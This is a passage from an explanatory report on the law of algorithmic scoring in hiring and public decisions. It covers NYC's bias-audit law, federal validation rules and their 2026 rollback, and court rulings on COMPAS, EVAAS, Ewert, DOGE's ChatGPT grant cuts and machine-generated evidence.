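In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

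The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside other material can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which they suggest may be because an employer with a poor result can reconsider whether it needed an audit.

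The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have demanded answers from employers that published nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Thrift's *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* (2026) notes that the department had found one violation among 32 employers. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same employers and found at least 17 possible violations, most of which the department had missed even though it only had to check whether a document was on a website.

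The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Validation under the Guidelines

The federal approach grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, forbids such barriers even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. This is the employment version of the *disparate impact*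 test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B.

The Guidelines turned the ruling into a procedure. They treat a selection method that has an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they accept three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion-related validity*: scores on the test rise and fall with some measure of performance in the job, such as output or error rates.
- *Content validity*: the test is a representative sample of the work, like a typing test for a typist. An employer cannot use this route for a test that claims to measure a trait such as intelligence or personality.
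- *Construct validity*: the test measures a particular trait, and that trait matters for doing the job well. The employer has to support both claims, which makes this the hardest route.

A vendor's brochure, testimonials from other customers and a test's popularity do not count as evidence that the test is valid. This matters for AI tools because employers often know little about them beyond what the vendor has said.

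*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which the Supreme Court decided under an earlier set of guidelines, shows what a criterion study involves and how it can fail. A North Carolina paper mill used tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, and shortly before trial it hired an industrial psychologist to validate them. He had supervisors in ten groups of jobs compare workers two at a time and pick the better one. He then checked whether the preferred workers had higher test scores. In some groups they did, but two supposedly interchangeable versions of the verbal test often gave different results for the same group.

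The Court rejected the study. Nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by "better", so a correlation between test scores and their choices showed little about how well people did the work. The study also covered mostly experienced, white workers in senior jobs, while many of the people who would take the tests were young, inexperienced and Black. Because the mill had disclosed its method and figures in full, the Court could see that the evidence did not support the tests.

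A modern employer would run into some of the same problems. Under the Guidelines, a correlation between scores and performance should normally be strong enough that chance alone would produce it no more than one time in 20. For a correlation $r$ among $n$ workers, the usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

Suppose that a résumé scorer has a correlation of 0.25 with supervisors' ratings in a warehouse. With 100 workers, the $t$ statistic is 2.56, above the threshold of about 1.98 for statistical significance, but with 30 workers it is 1.37, which is not significant. A small firm may therefore be unable to validate a tool that a large firm can. Even the large firm has not proved much, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings.

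The ratings may also be a poor measure of performance. Mukundan and colleagues note that a prestigious education can predict good ratings because both reflect earlier advantages and access to favourable assignments. A tool that rewards prestigious universities could then pass a criterion study without measuring anything about how people work. The Guidelines tell employers to consider bias in subjective ratings, but this is hard to do. Employers can't avoid the problem by going back to interviews, because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, those need validation too.

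The Guidelines would not have stopped the lottery either. They encourage every employer to use valid methods but require validation only after a test has shown an adverse impact, and a lottery normally has none. An employer can also avoid the duty to validate by changing the test until the gap between groups closes. The agencies wrote the Guidelines to prevent discrimination and left employers to avoid paying for useless tests. This is reasonable if employers notice when a test is useless, but they may not, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed.

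Under the Guidelines, an employer with a good validation study can keep it private until someone sues, so applicants may never see the evidence that a hiring tool is related to the job. Applicants in New York can read the published ratio, but it gives them no such evidence.

### The federal retreat

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful. Its opinion is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Under Title VII as Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate impact case has three steps:

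1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel keeps these steps but makes the second much easier for employers. It treats tests and other job requirements as "presumptively job-related", so employers can be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". The office also calls the Guidelines' technical validation process "incomprehensible" and far beyond what Title VII requires, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

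Its main argument is that almost every hiring method affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over its statistics may start making decisions by race to improve them. The opinion's example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department had to choose between using the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best and discarding them because of that racial pattern. According to the National Law Review, the validation duties have also long made testing programmes costly and difficult to defend.

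The worry about incentives is serious, and it applies to Local Law 144 too, because the law requires the publication of a ratio that an employer can improve by adjusting scores. But a validation study can let an employer keep a test without adjusting scores. If the validation procedure is too complicated, the agencies could simplify it. The Office of Legal Counsel instead accepts a connection that is plausible but not demonstrated. Under that standard, the employer that rejects people with low retention forecasts would have a fair chance of defending itself by saying that diligent people stay longer, without any evidence that its forecasts measure diligence.

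Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools. But according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already stopped investigating disparate impact. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

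On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable under Title VII. Since the statute does not define "job related", judges will have to decide how much evidence an employer needs. They could still ask for a validation study.

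Applicants may find it harder to get that far. On the same day, the EEOC ended a 1966 requirement that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. Investigators had often used those reports to decide where to look. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, said that erasing data "will make it harder to prove" discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argues that the agency can still subpoena the data when it needs them.

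### The case against Workday

Private lawsuits are now the main way to enforce the federal rule, and the best-known one over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He says he was turned down every time and that Workday's screening discriminates by race, age and disability.

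In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates or whether its recommendations predict job performance. But the rulings keep the vendor in court, and the vendor is more likely than any single employer to hold the records needed to answer both questions.

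Even so, the age claim may never produce a validation study. Under the federal law on age discrimination, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by proving that it rested on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity under Title VII. Because Local Law 144 does not cover age, a tool with a perfect audit in New York could still have the disparate impact on older applicants that Mobley alleges.

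### Illinois, Colorado and California

States have continued to make their own rules, mostly about disclosure. Since January 2026 Illinois has required notices about AI in employment decisions and banned its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Colorado's amended AI law will cover hiring as well as lending. The right to see and correct the data behind a refusal would help an applicant whose file lists the wrong job dates, but not one rejected because of accurate dates that are irrelevant to the job. The original 2024 act had also required employers to assess their systems for discrimination.

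California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The quality of an employer's testing for bias, or the lack of any testing, can count as evidence in a lawsuit, so employers have a reason to test even though the regulations don't require it.

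From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also require the larger businesses they cover to notify applicants before using automated technology to make a hiring decision without real human involvement. These businesses must explain the logic on request and generally let applicants opt out. They can refuse the opt-out if they use the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The lottery would fail this condition even though it treats every group alike, whereas neither Local Law 144 nor the Guidelines has a test it would fail. But the regulations set no standard for "works", and the employer is the first to judge whether its own tool does.

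### Whether to publish first

Regulators have good reason to start with disclosure. An employer can compute an impact ratio in an afternoon from counts of who applied and whom the tool selected. A criterion study takes months, needs enough workers for a clear result, and may be out of date when it ends if the vendor has replaced the model. If every employer had to wait for one, many would go back to unstructured interviews, which nobody has validated either.

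Published ratios can also support later legal claims. An applicant bringing a disparate impact case must first tie a disparity to a particular practice, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply that requirement strictly. An audit of one named tool provides much of the evidence the applicant needs. The EEOC no longer collects workforce data, so public audits may be among the few places where outsiders can find such figures.

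A company that expects an impact ratio of 0.6 risks a modest fine if it doesn't publish its audit and possibly a lawsuit if it does, and the city lets it decide for itself whether the law applies. The tools that most need examining are therefore the least likely to appear in the public record. A stricter definition of what the law covers and regular inspections would fix much of this, and the Comptroller's audit suggests that inspections would find many violations.

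Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under civil rights law the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). With little extra work, New York could add a line to the published audit summary for employers to state whether anyone has compared the tool's scores with job performance, and what they found. For many tools, probably no one has made that comparison.

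## Scores used by public authorities: three court rulings

When a public authority uses a score against someone, such as a teacher or a prisoner, that person can often ask a court to review the decision. Judges usually ask whether the official gave reasons and whether they are rational, but seldom decide whether the result was right. Between 2016 and 2018, courts in Wisconsin, Texas and Canada had to decide what this kind of review requires when part of the reason is a score calculated by a formula.

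### How judges review an official's reasons

The standard American example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case about seatbelts. In 1981 the federal road safety agency withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because it expected many people to detach the automatic belts. The Court rejected this explanation. The agency had ignored that an automatic belt works until someone detaches it, while an ordinary belt does nothing until someone buckles it. It had also given no reason for not requiring belts that nobody could detach. The Court found no "rational connection between facts and judgment", but it did not order the agency to keep the rule. The agency could have withdrawn it again with better reasons.

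Under the doctrine Bolinder (2026) summarises, a court should leave even an unwise decision alone if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose. But the court must first establish that the agency had legal authority to act.

Canadian judges put more weight on the reasons themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, whose citizenship an official had cancelled. The court held that where the law requires reasons, a justifiable outcome is not enough, and the official must justify the decision through the reasons actually given. Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces the passage. A court also may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying a better justification of its own. Applied to scores, this means that an official who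 relies on one must explain why it mattered.

Unlike the other two cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was decided on whether the stated reason was the real one. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But he had taken steps towards adding the question a week into his job, with no concern for voting rights, and his staff had first tried to get other agencies to request the data, according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Court concluded that this sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) points out that the reason was otherwise reasonable and reasonably explained, so it failed only because it was not the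 real one.

According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, four justices would also have rejected the decision on its merits because the evidence indicated that asking the question would make citizenship data less accurate. The majority did not accept that argument.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason, and he expected many similar challenges to follow. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, likewise argues that a reasonable justification should stand even if it hides the agency's real motive. This view has some merit, since officials often have several motives and a judge can only infer them from documents. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts rarely review such an extensive record, and that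 such review should be rare. A scoring program is easier to examine in one respect, because someone with access can change one input and run it again to see whether the score changes. In Wisconsin, neither the defendant nor the judges had that access.

### Loomis and the secret weights

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS compares a person with a group of similar offenders and rates the risk of *recidivism* (further offending) from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent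 recidivism.

The same report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, giving as reasons the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement followed by five under supervision.

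Loomis argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated the weights of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he could check the inputs. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he had received the same copy as the judge. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

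Being able to check the report's inputs was of limited use to Loomis. If the report had listed 12 arrests and the true number was 9, he could have had the figure corrected, but without the weights he could not have shown that the error affected his score. Correcting the inputs also would not have shown whether the formula predicts reoffending.

The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor or only compares each person with others of the same gender. Because the method was secret, nobody in the courtroom, including the judges, could settle the question. The court still concluded that the program's use of gender "promotes accuracy". Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but her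 colleagues had refused the offer without explanation.

The court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that:

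- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of scoring secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population;
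- Northpointe developed it for use by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often or how much to discount it. The fourth warning is the most striking because the court knew that the state had not validated the tool on its own population, but still let judges keep using it. Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required each judge to set out the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

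Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted that the score had received "little or no weight". If the score really made no difference, there was little reason to show it to the judge. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction seems hard to enforce, because a judge can sincerely but wrongly believe that a score made no difference, as research on automation bias suggests.

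### What studies of COMPAS found

The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed studies of COMPAS but wrote that it was not in a position to judge their scientific reliability. By 2016 the record was mixed:

| Year | People studied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | California prisoners | No sound evidence that COMPAS predicts reoffending |
| 2010 | California prisoners | 0.70 for offending in general, lower for violence |
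| 2012 | New York probationers | "Satisfactory" accuracy, put at 71 per cent |
| 2014 | Released prisoners | Four simple facts, such as age and number of arrests, predicted as well as COMPAS |
| 2016 | About 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida | More false alarms for black defendants than for white ones |

The 0.70 is an *area under the curve* (AUC), a common measure of how well a score ranks people. Take one person who reoffended and one who did not, both at random, and let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be their scores. Then

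$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0).$$

Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about seven times in ten. It does not mean that 70 per cent of the people COMPAS rates as high risk reoffend. The state cited a guide for courts that reported AUCs for COMPAS from 0.50 to 0.73 across several studies, so at the low end COMPAS did no better than chance.

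The Broward study, by the news organisation ProPublica, started a long argument. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe answered that a given rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Later work by statisticians, including Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that both statements can be true. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high-risk ratings that prove right, and FNR the share of its reoffenders whom the tool misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

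$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool rates people in two groups for their risk of reoffending. In each group, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk reoffend, and the tool rates 60 per cent of reoffenders high-risk. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool wrongly flags 40 per cent of those who do not. If 40 per cent of the second group reoffends, it wrongly flags about 27 per cent of those who do not. No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while they reoffend at different rates, unless the tool is perfect. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most for the decision. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, so part of the difference between the groups' recorded rates may come from arrest patterns.

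Other researchers reused the Florida data. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS classified about 65 per cent of defendants correctly, compared with about 67 per cent for a simple model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. Untrained people recruited online did about as well as COMPAS. In 2020 a team that included Jennifer Skeem, who had co-written the critical California report of 2007, found that algorithms did better than people under more realistic conditions, for example when people were not told after each case whether they had been right. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. The mistake inflated the reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent but did not change the rates of false alarms in the two groups.

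These studies support the modest claim that COMPAS ranks people better than chance. They also weaken the case for secrecy. If two publicly known facts predict about as well as the secret formula, a court could use a points table that any defendant can recompute, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, most of the evidence since 2016 comes from one county where officials used the scores before trial, so it does not establish how well COMPAS works for sentencing in Wisconsin.

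### Houston's teachers

Teachers in Houston got further than Loomis by attacking the same kind of secrecy, because the score could cost them their jobs. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the average growth across Texas. It divides the result by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate:

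$$\text{TGI} = \frac{\text{estimated effect of the teacher}}{\text{standard error}}.$$

A Teacher Gain Index (TGI) between −1 and 1 meant that EVAAS had detected no difference from the average, and a TGI below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged head teachers partly by whether it met that goal.

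In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dealt separately with two of the teachers' claims. The first was that they could not check whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, using the right data and working software. Smith called correct calculation "accuracy", a narrower meaning than output accuracy. The second claim was that even a correctly calculated score had no rational connection to a teacher's effectiveness.

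He sided with the teachers on the first claim. SAS would not show its code to them or to the district, and the district never checked the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even though he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could. One person's score also depended on everyone else's. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because correcting one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change all the others.

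Judge Smith relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court held that they were denied due process because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested. Smith thought teachers likewise needed a way to test their own scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, writing that when a public body uses a secret algorithm that does not allow a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

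The teachers lost on the second claim. They argued that EVAAS was biased against teachers of certain types of classes, fluctuated widely, and disagreed with other measures of good teaching. Judge Smith assumed for the sake of argument that these criticisms were correct. But the Constitution requires only a rational link between the method and a legitimate aim, which allows governments to use "blunt tools" that "may produce only marginal results". A Tennessee judge had said that rating teachers by whether the Nashville baseball team had a winning season, for example, would fail this test. One of the teachers' own experts had also accepted that fairly good evidence linked EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on test results.

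Judge Smith showed how forgiving the test is by describing another Tennessee ruling, on teachers' bonuses and a similar SAS product. The judge in that case had reasoned that a civil claim succeeds if it is 51 per cent likely to be true, so a method with a 68 per cent confidence level must be rational. The two percentages measure different things. A 68 per cent confidence level describes how often the method's estimates fall within one standard error of the truth, not the probability that a teacher with a low rating teaches badly.

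In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 teachers are exactly average and 100 are poor, with a true position of −2. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of the average teachers, or 143, will score below −1 by bad luck, along with about 84 of the poor ones. Only 37 per cent of the teachers below −1 are then really poor, although the method's confidence level is still 68 per cent. The stricter cut-off of −2 produces fewer false alarms but misses about half of the poor teachers.

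Judge Smith had decided only that the procedural claim could go to trial, and the parties settled before it did. According to a union press release in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. The national teachers' union AFT reported that the district would also pay $237,000 in legal costs. Under those terms, the district could start dismissing teachers over scores again if it bought a fully open program, even if that program's scores measured teaching poorly.

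### The formula in Arkansas

A dispute in Arkansas shows what people can find once they can examine a formula. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. Many lost hours although their condition had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

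Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit revealed how the algorithm worked. The company that installed it had used a version that left out diabetes-related problems, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The coding error produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly reducing their hours. Someone like Dobbs could have checked every answer on her assessment, as Loomis could check his 21 questions, without finding either error.

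These were calculation errors, the kind Judge Smith wanted teachers to be able to find. Correcting them would not show that the intended formula gave people the care they needed. Showing that would require tracking what happened to those people. In 2018 a state judge stopped the programme from using the algorithm because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. His ruling did not depend on the errors, although they had made the dispute notorious.

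### Ewert and the duty to check

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) was about validity from the start, and secrecy was not an issue. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had assessed him with five psychological and statistical tools, including a psychopathy checklist and several measures of the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Staff considered some of the results when deciding on his security level, temporary absences and whether to recommend parole.

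Researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained about this in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. At the trial, 15 years after Ewert first complained, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools to some degree. He could not say whether the effect was small enough to be tolerable.

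Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". A lower court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he did not have to show this, because the legal question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might not work for people like him, but had done nothing to confirm that they did.

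This puts the burden on the party that can meet it. Suppose that 30 per cent of non-Indigenous prisoners with a certain score reoffend, and a researcher wants to know whether the true figure for Indigenous prisoners is 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

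released prisoners with that score in each group. One prisoner cannot collect those records, while the prison service already holds many of them. The trial judge had found that the research would be challenging but feasible, and the service had done similar work on other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

The government argued that a risk score cannot be "accurate" and can only predict more or less well. A similar argument makes it difficult to challenge a poor credit score under the accuracy principle in European data protection law. The Canadian majority answered that, for scores, the duty of accuracy means taking steps to rely on tests that predict strongly rather than poorly. It added that an inaccurate test could also underestimate danger and put the public at risk. Two dissenting judges held that the service had to record a prisoner's test result correctly, but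 that this law did not require it to study whether the test was any good.

Ewert's constitutional claim failed because he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk, and uncertainty about the tools' accuracy was not enough. The Houston teachers lost under a similar standard. Ewert's statutory claim succeeded because Parliament had written a duty of accuracy into law. Neither Loomis nor the teachers could invoke an equivalent law.

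The court declared that the service had breached its duty and must research the tools if it wanted to keep using them. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them. But the declaration did not undo any decision about Ewert, who would have to go back to court to challenge one.

### Officials who decide with AI

Courts have since begun to review decisions that officials made with the help of AI. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian who had been refused a Canadian work permit objected that the immigration department had used software called Chinook to process his application. The Federal Court judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the material but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He then applied *Vavilov*, under which the question was whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. This keeps the case simple,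 but an applicant cannot tell from reasonable-looking reasons whether the software left out something in their favour before the officer read the file.

An American judge examined the tool more closely in May 2026. The case concerned more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had cancelled in April 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, had chosen the grants. To find links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), they gave ChatGPT short project descriptions and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, in under 120 characters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. CBS News reported that DOGE's staff admitted they had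 not examined any applications.

Every cancelled grant on the list could therefore have a readable reason beside it. One project labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The format also put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation may only have justified an answer the model had already given.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the discrimination, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

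The judge reviewed both the reasons and the way officials had used the tool. She found the prompts ill-defined and lacking in context, the Miami Herald reported, and contrasted the method with the agency's normal grant review. These criticisms come close to a finding that the labels were invalid. But her legal grounds did not require such a finding, so nobody had to measure how often ChatGPT's labels matched those of a careful reader. The cancellations would have been unlawful even if every label had been correct, because DOGE had no power to make them and the government may not cancel grants for the views they express.

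The harder case would be an agency that has legal authority and a lawful aim but sorts applications with an AI system that nobody has tested. Under *State Farm*, a judge could ask the agency why it trusted the system, and an agency that had ignored known errors might well lose. But if the agency offered a plausible explanation and a few favourable test results, an American court would probably accept them without deciding whether the system worked. A statute like the one in *Ewert* would let the judge ask what the agency had done to check whether the system worked.

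## Machine-generated evidence in court

In most of the earlier cases, someone disclosed a reason without showing that it was correct. At trial, a party may instead offer the output of a machine that has tested well but whose workings nobody can explain. The judge must then decide whether proof of accuracy can make up for the missing explanation. American judges have some practice with this, because for more than thirty years they have had to ask whether an expert witness's method works.

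### The test for expert witnesses

The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts rejected their experts for using methods that scientists did not generally accept. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. The trial judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable, and can consider:

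- whether anyone has tested the method, or could;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

In a footnote in *Daubert*, the Supreme Court explained that the reliability of scientific evidence depends on its scientific validity. This makes the decision one of the few American rulings that require validity directly.

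Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the evidence rules, includes a recent example in its meeting papers. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used two commercial tools to value patents. He could not explain how the first tool calculated its scores, and the judge found his use of it unreliable. He understood the second tool, but he had given equal weight to its inputs, including the number of inventors, without any reason to think that they reflected a patent's value. The judge rejected that analysis too, so a method that its user can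 fully explain may still be found unreliable.

The other example is *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust. An expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. When the court tested Copilot, the same prompt produced a different figure each time.

### Output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through face recognition software and tells the jury that it matched the defendant. The officer knows how to operate the program but not how often it is wrong. If no expert testifies, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

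The other federal rules provide little protection. A party must show that an item is authentic, and Rule 901(b)(9) lets it do so with evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". But the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree, and under Rule 902(13) a written certificate can replace the witness. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, but appeals courts have held that the judge must assume the evidence is true when assessing that value.

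Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested a rule to close this gap. The committee published a draft, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. Under the text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), machine-generated evidence offered without an expert must satisfy Rule 702 if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the looser test in Rule 901(b)(9) would still apply to ordinary machines like electric scales.

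The committee did not want to encourage trials without experts. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts its proposals, compared the rule to a road sign that reads "Go Back". He hoped parties would see the requirements and call an expert instead.

### A dog with 800 correct answers

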